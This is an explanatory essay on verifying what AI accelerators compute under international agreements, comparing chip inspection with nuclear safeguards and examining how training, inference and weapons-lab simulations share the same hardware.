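# General-purpose AI hardware and verifying what a chip is computing

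## What accelerators do and what an agreement would check

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that carries out very large numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its competitors first developed for drawing images. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). AI companies use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well, and then use the same kind of chip to run the finished model for customers. Universities and national laboratories use accelerators for scientific simulations, including some that concern nuclear weapons.

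Training the leading AI models takes thousands of accelerators, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain, so governments have begun to treat them as a way to control AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones. Researchers have also drafted international agreements under which states would keep their chips but give up certain uses of them, above all training ever more capable models. Such an agreement would require checking what the chips compute. This is much harder than checking where they are, largely because the chips do nearly the same arithmetic whatever they are used for.

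### What the chip computes

A deep learning model is in effect a series of matrix multiplications, as the chapter *All About Rooflines* of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* explains. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices consists of ordinary multiplications and additions. The numbers in a model's matrices are its weights, and a large language model has many billions of them. To process an input, the chip turns it into numbers, multiplies those by the weights of the first layer, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer.

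One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). Multiplying a matrix of $n$ rows and $k$ columns by one of $k$ rows and $m$ columns produces $nm$ results, each of which takes $k$ multiplications and about as many additions, so the full multiplication takes about $2nkm$ FLOP. FLOP measure the size of a job and are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measure the speed of a machine.

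Accelerators are built around this operation. The same textbook's *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 such cores and its successor, the B200, has 148. *How to Think About TPUs* describes the same basic design for a TPU. The cores multiply any matrices the software loads, and no part of the chip is specific to chatbots or weapons research.

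The largest jobs need more than one chip. Several accelerators, commonly eight, share a server, called a node, and exchange data over very fast links. A wider network joins the nodes into a cluster. The interconnect is the entire network that carries data between accelerators, both within and between nodes. A data centre is the building, which may house several clusters. The building may not be the right unit for an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under a single entity's control, even when those chips are in many different places.

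### A training step and an inference request

A workload is whatever computation a chip or cluster is running at a given time. The two that matter most here are training, which changes a model's weights, and inference, which runs a finished model on new inputs without changing its weights.

To train a language model with 70 billion weights, software splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes a batch of them at each step. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights in each, and predict each next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong they were. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer back to the first and compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight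 changed slightly.

The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that a single layer makes plain. Let the layer compute $Y = XW$, where $X$ is its input and $W$ its weights. That takes one matrix multiplication. The backward pass begins with $G$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$, and needs two multiplications of the same size: $X^{T}G$ gives the gradient for the layer's weights, and $GW^{T}$ gives the gradient that the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. Per token, then, the forward pass costs roughly 2 FLOP for every weight in the model and the backward pass roughly 4. (The estimate leaves out some smaller operations.)

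Different groups of chips usually hold copies of the same model and process different parts of the batch, so each group ends up with different gradients. The groups must average these gradients before they adjust the weights, or the copies would no longer match. With one two-byte gradient per weight, a 70-billion-weight model has 140 gigabytes of gradients to combine at every step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as hundreds or thousands of accelerators working for weeks or months through thousands or millions of these updates.

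At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training this model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second (a plausible rate for an H100), would finish in about 18 days.

An inference request takes much less computation than training. In the first phase, called prefill, the chips run a forward pass over all the prompt's tokens together. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. There is no backward pass to compute gradients, and the model's weights do not change. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, or half a second of one chip's time at the rate assumed above. In practice it takes longer, because during decode the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every new token. Arithmetic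 speed therefore limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode (Kimpson 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Even so, the cluster that could train the model in 18 days could also answer thousands of such requests every second.

Training and inference use the same hardware and most of the same arithmetic, but only training has a backward pass, and Shavit points out that inference needs far less communication between chips. That difference in traffic could help an outside observer tell them apart, although some work combines the two. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates text and then learns from it. The purpose of a training run is harder to determine. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

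### The operator and the verifier

An agreement about chips involves at least two parties, an operator that runs the chips and makes declarations about them, and a verifier that checks the declarations. Many papers call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. Either party could be a government. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an international agreement, a state might answer for the private companies on its territory, and the verifier might be another state's agency or an independent body.

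The operator would declare which clusters it owns and what it uses them for. The declared use is by far the more sensitive of the two. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, it would cover model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's main assets, so they want the checking done inside secure systems that release little more than a verdict. They would also check only work on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else.

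Proposals differ a great deal in how much they require of a declaration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that customers for exported chips state their line of business, their intended workloads and the regions where they will deploy the chips, and acknowledge a list of prohibited uses. The provider would then compare the statement with official records. A biology laboratory's purchase of an unusual amount of computing power, for example, might prompt questions. The check is cheap and could start soon, but it tests only whether a declared use is plausible for that customer. The paper recommends it mainly for countries with a low risk of smuggling, or as one measure among several.

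At the other end is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its Article VII would let countries keep using their chips for existing AI services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, if inspectors could verify that nobody was using them for prohibited large-scale training. The treaty presents this as an incentive to join, since the surest way to prevent such training would be for the chips not to exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers the same arrangement and points out that if a model is capable enough to do forbidden research, running it can't be assumed harmless, so the verifier also has to determine what the inference is for.

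Verifiers have to decide how hard they expect the operator to try to deceive them. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This seems a reasonable description of a company that could lose its licence, or of a state that values the treaty. A real chance of being caught is enough to deter such a party, but detection can still be hard because a state's hackers may be the ones doing the concealing.

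### Four terms from nuclear safeguards

The closest working precedent for chip verification is nuclear safeguards, the inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from safeguards, though some terms have changed meaning.

The first term is diversion. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it, under the agreements that most states have with the agency, as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities in order to make weapons or "for purposes unknown". This definition depends on purpose, so material can be diverted without being moved. For chips, it is more useful to define diversion narrowly, as moving declared items to an undeclared place or user. For example, an operator diverts chips if it declares 10,000 accelerators in one hall and then moves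 1,000 of them to an undeclared warehouse or sells them to an undeclared buyer.

Misuse means using declared items, at their declared location, for an undeclared purpose. The IAEA's example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium, while the reactor and its declared fuel stay where they should be. Similarly, an operator might declare that its 10,000 chips run a chatbot and then train a new model on them at night. Inspectors could not detect this by counting the chips, because none would be missing.

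A declaration can be checked for correctness and for completeness, a distinction Laura Rockwood, for many years a lawyer at the IAEA, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. To verify correctness, inspectors establish that the state has not diverted the material it declared. To verify completeness, they establish that it has no undeclared material or activities. For chips, a declaration is correct if what the operator declared is true, and complete if the operator declared everything it should have. Suppose an operator reports that 4,000 of its chips spent ten days adapting an existing model to medical text. If the chips trained a different model, the declaration is incorrect. If the report is accurate but leaves out what the other 6,000 chips did, or leaves out a second hall across town, the declaration is incomplete.

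For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. Then in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme outside them. The IAEA acknowledges that its system until then had only a limited ability to deal with completeness. Hans Blix, its director general at the time, later compared the approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. He also admitted that no system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. Rockwood argues that this is no reason to stop looking, because inspectors can still search for signs of such activities, and a thorough search that finds nothing justifies a good deal of confidence.

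Baker and colleagues apply these ideas to chips and conclude that a verifier must establish four things: declared workloads took place as described, those workloads comply with the rules, declared clusters did no large undeclared work, and no large undeclared clusters exist. The first two are separate because an operator can honestly declare a workload that the agreement forbids. An operator that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four the verifier checks least well, so the chance of detecting cheating under the whole agreement is roughly the chance of detecting it there.

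### Ten thousand chips in a named hall

Checking where chips are looks like the part of verification most similar to arms control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version that could begin at once if states allowed it, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They treat verifying what the chips run as a separate goal.

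Checking what accelerators compute needs to be separate from counting them. Suppose that inspectors visit once a month and confirm that a named hall still holds the same 10,000 accelerators, which the operator has declared are serving customers. On the figures above, the operator could have trained a new 70-billion-weight model between two visits with twelve days to spare, and the count would have been the same. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the hardware, since computing power has many more legitimate uses than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track.

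To close that gap, a verifier needs evidence about the computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates checks on chip activity, meant to catch a prohibited workload in progress, from audits of declared training runs, meant to expose a false declaration later. Both require some access to the hall or its records, and an operator with secrets to protect will want to limit that access. The promises about use that are worth writing into an agreement therefore depend on what a verifier can learn about the use of those 10,000 chips with limited access, and on how often it will be wrong.

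## What possession shows: enriched uranium and AI chips

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. A general-purpose item has many uses, and nothing about the item shows which use is under way. An item can be dual-use without being general-purpose, though people often treat the terms as equivalent because accelerators fit both descriptions. A comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists both nuclear weapons and AI as dual-use, but only AI as general-purpose.

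An inspector can learn something about how an item is used just by finding it, if the item has few uses. The usual example is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as HEU, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Friess, Kütt and colleagues explain that all nuclear explosives need a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, most commonly HEU or plutonium.

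The argument that chips are different from uranium has four steps:

1. HEU has few civilian uses.
2. A stock of HEU that its holder cannot explain is therefore evidence of a weapons programme.
3. Accelerators have many ordinary uses.
4. Holding accelerators is therefore weak evidence of any one use.

Probability theory gives "weak evidence" an exact meaning. Let $V$ be the claim that the holder is violating an agreement, and $E$ what the inspector finds. Then

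$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(\text{not } V \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid \text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)}$$

The fraction just after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a violator and a compliant holder would produce the same finding. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of states with a secret weapons programme would have an unexplained stock of HEU, compared with 1% of other states. Finding such a stock then multiplies the odds of a violation by 50. In the hall with 10,000 declared accelerators, secret training does not change the count, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and counting the accelerators leaves the odds of a violation unchanged.

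### The civilian uses of highly enriched uranium

HEU has few civilian uses. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025. Unirradiated HEU has not yet been in a running reactor. About 1,100 tonnes of it are in weapons or available for them. The other 140 tonnes, or 11%, include fuel for naval and research reactors and American material awaiting dilution to a lower enrichment. Naval fuel is also military, so the civilian share is well below 11%.

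Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, and HEU lets a small core produce an intense beam. Germany declared 0.42 tonnes of HEU in research reactors, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Reactors also irradiate uranium targets to make molybdenum-99, the source of the technetium-99m used in many medical scans. For decades the targets were HEU, but by 2023 the main producers outside Russia had switched to uranium enriched to below 20%. A few power reactors also use HEU. IPFM reports that two Chinese units run on HEU fuel from Russia, though it relies on an industry source for the second.

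Low-enriched uranium can now replace highly enriched uranium (HEU) in much of this work, so a state that starts producing HEU "for isotopes" has more to explain than it would have had in 1980.

The IAEA measures such stocks in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For HEU, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. IPFM estimates that states without nuclear weapons hold about 4 tonnes of HEU, which is at most 160 significant quantities. Hardly anyone concludes that these states are planning 160 bombs, because all of the material is under IAEA safeguards and the holders can point to reactors that need it.

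The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "unexplained". Iran is the clearest recent case. The IAEA reported that in mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities, and no other state without nuclear weapons was producing such material. Western governments saw no credible civilian purpose for it. Yet the agency said at the time that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The stock was strong evidence that Iran could build one quickly, and good grounds for asking why it wanted that option, but it did not show what Iran intended.

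Possessing HEU is incriminating mainly when the holder has promised not to make bombs and has no other good use for it. An extra tonne in Russia or the United States would reveal little, since both openly have nuclear weapons. IPFM finds no HEU under international safeguards apart from the 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes in France.

### The exception for naval fuel

States also use highly enriched uranium to fuel submarines, so possessing it is even weaker evidence of a weapons program, including for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain fuel their submarines with weapons-grade uranium, and India is producing highly enriched uranium for naval propulsion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but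 not from having nuclear-powered ships.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets such a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use. The state must tell the agency what it is doing and promise not to use the material in weapons. It must also keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details of it. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the agency about using the provision, which no state had used before.

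Under this exception, the IAEA could know that a state had a tonne of weapons-grade uranium but be unable to check directly what the state was doing with it. Similarly, counting 10,000 accelerators doesn't show an inspector what they are computing. Physical barriers can help with uranium. Australia's partners plan to supply its reactors as sealed, welded units, which would make it hard to remove fuel unnoticed. Sealing a hall of chips would keep the chips inside, but they could still run a different program.

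### Enrichment plants

Comparing chips with highly enriched uranium is a little unfair, because uranium is a material that machines process and a chip is a machine. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a cluster is more like an enrichment plant. Shavit makes this comparison and notes that the same types of centrifuge that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it for bombs if the operator runs them for longer and in a different configuration.

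One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Enriching natural uranium to 4% for reactor fuel takes roughly three quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90% for a weapon. Finding an enrichment plant therefore does not reveal which of the two its owner wants to make. In the 1960s, American officials expected intelligence to find most nuclear facilities, but they expected to need inspectors to learn what went on inside.

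IAEA inspectors have several ways of checking a plant's declared use. They weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave, and analyse samples from them, to check that the uranium-235 that went in equals what came out as product and waste, within measurement error. They also wipe surfaces in the plant with cloths, which laboratories examine for particles more enriched than the operator declared. At some plants, detectors on the pipes monitor the enrichment of the gas. Inspectors can also enter the cascade halls at short notice to see whether the pipes match the declared design.

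In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant found two cascades connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later found that the plant's data did not contradict this. The inspectors had detected both the new configuration and traces of what it produced, but they still needed the operator's records to interpret them.

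A cluster of AI chips offers much less physical evidence of how it has been used than an enrichment plant does. Training produces a file of weights, which the operator can copy to another site or delete, and the computation leaves no residue that inspectors could wipe up with a cloth. The operator can also change what the cluster does by loading different software, whereas changing what a centrifuge cascade makes may require workers to alter its pipes.

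The accounting used for uranium carries over better to chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing power is finite, so the more of it a verifier can account for, the less remains for undeclared work. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. The 18-day training run described earlier needs about 4.4 million. If the operator can account for 95% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 are about 8% of what such a run needs. But while an inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without the operator's help, confirming that a declared job used a million chip-hours requires evidence about the computation itself. The calculation also leaves out any chips the verifier does not know about.

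Access to AI clusters is also harder to negotiate than access to nuclear plants. A nuclear plant does little except nuclear work, so its inspectors learn little about the rest of the state. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who looks closely enough to rule out secret training might learn about all of them. The enrichment plant is a good model of the problem, but its inspectors have physical evidence and a degree of access that chip inspectors would lack.

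### What size and wiring can show

Defenders of the nuclear analogy often reply that chips come from a very concentrated industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) counters that smugglers already evade chip controls and that the concentration will not last. This dispute matters for controlling who gets chips, but it has little bearing on what possession shows, since a chip with a perfectly documented history can still run anything.

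The number of chips someone owns is better evidence of their use than possession alone. A single accelerator might be doing almost anything, but 10,000 are far more than a small project needs, and few organisations can pay for them. The network that joins the chips narrows the possibilities further, because it is expensive and some jobs need it much more than others.

If the same 70-billion-weight model trains on 4 million tokens per step, the 10,000 chips finish a step in about 0.4 seconds, so the copies of the model have to average their gradients, 140 gigabytes each, more than twice a second. Serving customers requires far less traffic between nodes. One node can hold the entire model, so the heavy traffic stays inside it, and 10,000 requests a second, at about 6 kilobytes of text each, come to only 60 megabytes a second for the whole cluster. An operator that only wants to run this chatbot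 therefore has little reason to pay for a fast network between nodes. If every secret trainer built such a network but only one in five honest chatbot providers did (these figures are also invented), finding one would multiply the odds of secret training by five.

The argument from general-purpose use leaves out this evidence. A single accelerator has many ordinary uses, but there are fewer for 10,000 of them on one fast network.

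Still, the ratio will probably fall below five. Companies that both train and serve models have good reason to build clusters that can do either, so that they can move chips between the two. The largest models are also now served across multiple nodes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described spreading its V3 model over 320 GPUs to generate answers, which requires a fast network even without any training. As more honest operators buy such networks, finding one becomes weaker evidence of training.

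An operator that knows how inspectors reason can also avoid building anything conspicuous. Harack and colleagues concede that an enormous data centre could be revealing in one situation. If developers could not train a model across several sites, and a state accepted a large extra cost to put all its chips in one place, it would most likely be building an immense model. But they do not rely on this signal, because they make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If spreading the work turns out to be inefficient, size will keep some value as evidence. Even then, a state intent on cheating might well accept the inefficiency, and the inference would work best against operators who were not trying to hide.

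AI chips also have no natural equivalent of the significant quantity. Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, and AI Frontiers argues that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. Any limit on cluster size would therefore be a judgement. It would also need regular revision because, as Daley notes, better algorithms could let a training run below the limit produce a model the limit was meant to prevent.

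A cluster's size and wiring are most useful for deciding where to look. A verifier with too few inspectors should send them to the large, tightly networked clusters before the scattered small ones. On arrival, the inspectors could infer that the operator can run very large jobs whose parts must constantly exchange data. Such jobs include training a frontier model and running large scientific simulations, including those that nuclear weapons laboratories run.

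## The same chips in science and nuclear stockpile simulation

The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, but it still has about 3,700 stockpiled warheads, and they are ageing. Plutonium decays, the explosives and plastics around it change over the decades, and replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, dates the Stockpile Stewardship Program to 1995. The programme has to show, without nuclear explosions, that the warheads would still work and would not go off by accident.

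Maintaining a nuclear stockpile relies heavily on simulation. Physicists divide a virtual warhead into small cells, calculate how the pressure, temperature and density in each cell change over a very short time, and repeat this for as many steps as they need. They compare the results with records of old tests and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

The main American machine for this work is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators in 11,136 nodes (Tom's Hardware, *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*). It ranks second in the latest TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 1.809 exaflops, or $1.809 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

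Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, uses 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely needs. AMD's rated speed for the MI300A with 16-bit numbers is close to Nvidia's for the H100. If each of El Capitan's chips sustained the $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second assumed earlier for an H100, the machine could train the 70-billion-weight model in about four days.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which also designs nuclear weapons, has put a commercial language model on one of its supercomputers. The machine, Venado, was installed in 2024 and has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. It reached 98.5 petaflops on Linpack. In January 2025 OpenAI and the laboratory announced that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would run on Venado for researchers at all three American weapons laboratories. They also planned to move the machine to a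 classified network.

The laboratory's next machine, Mission, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and run only classified work. It replaces an older system, Crossroads. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) projects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. A sister machine, Vision, will use the same platform for open research, including biomedicine and energy, so an inspector who saw only the hardware could not tell which machine was working on warheads. NNSA (2026) expects both to run simulations and AI agents.

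### The same hardware elsewhere

HPC7, sixth on the current TOP500 list, is a civilian supercomputer owned by the Italian energy company Eni. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists the same server model, accelerator and interconnect for HPC7 and El Capitan. Its descriptions of the two machines differ only in the operating system, though El Capitan is much larger. Germany's JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps use the GH200, as Venado does.

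Some machines serve several kinds of user. Lux, which opened in 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), half of its time goes to a government science programme whose projects include fusion plant design and river forecasting, and the other half is for sale.

Chinese practice is harder to document. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons institute had bought American chips, including Nvidia's, despite export restrictions. The fastest machine on the list, LineShine in Shenzhen, reaches 2.198 exaflops without accelerators, using Chinese-designed processors with 304 cores each. The list does not show who uses it. LineShine suggests that a state can run simulations on the largest scale without accelerators, so an agreement that counted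 only accelerators would miss some very powerful computers.

### Number formats

Simulation and AI differ in the precision of their arithmetic. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits. The 16-bit formats common in AI have two or three, and newer chips also support 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Low precision can ruin a simulation because rounding errors accumulate. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format has no room for the last digit. A program that counted up by 1 would never get past 2,048. A physics code that adds millions of small changes to large quantities risks the same failure, so physicists usually choose 64 bits. AI tolerates much more error, because a model's weights are estimates from noisy data and one slightly wrong weight among billions rarely matters.

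Numbers with fewer bits also take less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can do many more operations per second with them. As AI has come to dominate sales, designers have given more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. The table shows the makers' rated speeds for matrix multiplication, in teraflops ($10^{12}$ FLOP per second).

| Accelerator | 64-bit | 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
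| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 | 2,500 | 32 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 1.2 | 2,250 | about 1,900 |

Native 64-bit speed more than tripled between the A100 and the H100, then fell by almost half in the B200 and nearly disappeared in the B300. An agreement might use 64-bit speed to separate scientific chips from AI chips in two ways, but both have problems. It could leave chips with strong 64-bit arithmetic to scientists and control those built for low precision, or it could be based on the expectation that AI chips would be of little use to a weapons laboratory.

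### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit operations

A chip can produce 64-bit results without 64-bit hardware, by a method similar to long multiplication. For example, a calculator that can only multiply two-digit numbers can be used to find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number in half and multiplying the parts: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Adding the four products, each shifted to its proper place, gives exactly 7,006,652.

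The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this with whole matrices. The fraction part of a 64-bit number has 53 significant bits. Software scales the numbers in matrix $A$ and splits them into eight slices of 7 bits, $A_1$ to $A_8$, beginning with the most significant, and does the same for $B$. It then calculates

$$AB \approx \sum_{i+j \le 9} A_i B_j$$

Each $A_iB_j$ is a multiplication of small integers, which the chip's 8-bit units can do without rounding because they add up the products in 32-bit registers. The software can skip 28 of the 64 pairs of slices because their contribution is too small to matter, leaving 36 low-precision multiplications in place of one 64-bit multiplication.

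The slices in a row share a scale, so if a row mixes very large and very small numbers, the small ones lose digits. Adding slices restores accuracy but requires more multiplications.

Whether this saves time depends on the chip. The method in *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota, 2024) ran faster than Nvidia's standard 64-bit routine on consumer GPUs, which have very little 64-bit hardware. It also made a simulation of quantum circuits up to 4.33 times faster while keeping 64-bit accuracy. On an H100, 8-bit arithmetic is only about 30 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic, so 36 multiplications would save no time. A newer version of the scheme needs only about 15. It finds the remainder of the answer after division by each of about 15 small numbers, then reconstructs the full answer from the remainders. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura reported in 2025 that on the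 GH200, the chip in Venado, this version was 1.4 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit units for large matrices and used less energy.

Nvidia now advertises emulated 64-bit speed. It rates the Rubin GPU at 33 teraflops for native 64-bit arithmetic and 200 teraflops for 64-bit matrix multiplication emulated on low-precision units. A weapons laboratory is buying Rubin GPUs for Mission, which will run its classified simulations.

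The Ozaki scheme helps only with dense matrices, but many simulations use sparse ones, in which nearly every entry is zero because each cell interacts only with its neighbours. The chip then spends most of its time fetching data from memory. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops on HPCG, a benchmark that imitates such work. That is less than 1% of its Linpack speed.

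Codes of this kind need little native 64-bit speed, even though emulation does not help them. Each non-zero entry takes about 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and requires one multiplication and one addition. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes a second from memory, enough for some 1.3 teraflops of this work, and its remaining 64-bit units can do about 1.2. So although the B300 has the least 64-bit hardware of the AI chips in the table, it could process these entries nearly as fast as its memory supplies them. It would be a poor choice for dense 64-bit work without emulation, but a physicist could still use it for codes like these.

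Restricting chips to high precision does not prevent AI work either. Any number that fits a 16-bit format also fits a 64-bit one, so a 64-bit unit can do AI arithmetic, only more slowly. If El Capitan had no low-precision hardware and trained at its Linpack speed, it would take about 40 days instead of four to train the 70-billion-weight model. LineShine would take about 33 days. These figures are optimistic, because training seldom runs as efficiently as a benchmark and 64-bit weights take four times as much memory as 16-bit ones. A tenfold delay matters much less to a state with a secret programme and a year to spare than to a company racing its competitors.

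A regulator could therefore use precision to rank chips by how quickly they can train a model, but not to justify a rule that treats some chips as scientific and therefore harmless.

### What chips do on a shared machine

An observer might still be able to infer something about a job from the units it uses. The best public evidence comes from Perlmutter, an open-science supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with 7,168 A100 GPUs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses readings that the machine collected every ten seconds throughout March 2025, covering 75,703 jobs.

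Of these jobs, 44% used only the ordinary 64-bit units. Another 18% used both those units and the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, and only 6% used tensor cores alone. Steady 64-bit activity is a reasonable sign of science, since AI has almost no use for it. Tensor activity is a weaker sign of AI, because an A100's tensor cores can also multiply 64-bit matrices. It will become an even weaker sign if scientists adopt emulation, which would move more of their work to low-precision units.

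Memory often limits physics jobs, just as it limits a language model generating an answer. In the same data, Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of jobs as limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

A large training run would probably stand out more by its size. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node of four GPUs, and jobs were limited to 48 hours. An operator could save a long run's progress and resume it in a new job, but a series of two-day jobs on thousands of GPUs would look odd in these records. The figures count jobs, not chip-hours, so a few big jobs may account for a much larger share of the machine's work than of its jobs. They also come from an open laboratory whose users had no reason to disguise their work.

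Physics programs and language models look more alike in power readings. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 18 workloads on two kinds of GPU. On AMD's MI300X, a close relative of the chip in El Capitan, they recorded power every one or two milliseconds. They discarded readings below half of the chip's rated power and sorted the rest into bands, which gave each program a profile of how often it drew each level of power. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar profiles.

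One group contained language models answering prompts, an image generator, and several physics codes. The physics codes included LULESH, an unclassified program from Livermore that imitates the shock calculations in larger codes, and LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. The programs in the group have little in common except heavy use of the chip. For most of them, about 90% of the power readings exceeded the chip's rated power.

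Jain and colleagues then tested Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model that the algorithm had not seen. Its power profile most closely matched that of MILC, which simulates the forces between quarks. The distance between the two profiles was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means they have the same shape. The researchers used MILC to predict how the language model's power would respond to a lower clock speed, and were off by about 5%.

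The same program could also change groups. MILC had a low-power profile on a small problem and a mixed one on a larger problem, and Llama models moved between groups as they answered more prompts at once. The profile seems to depend more on how fully a program uses the chip than on the program's purpose.

Power readings may still be able to separate physics from AI. The study was meant to help manage electricity, and its profiles discard the order of the readings, which contains useful information. It put LSMS, a materials code, in the same group as the language models, although LSMS's power over time looks quite different. LSMS leaves the GPU nearly idle for long stretches and then draws a burst of power, in cycles of tens of seconds, whereas Llama processes a prompt and answers it in a few seconds. A verifier would want to keep that timing, because relying on power levels alone would raise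 false alarms about physics work.

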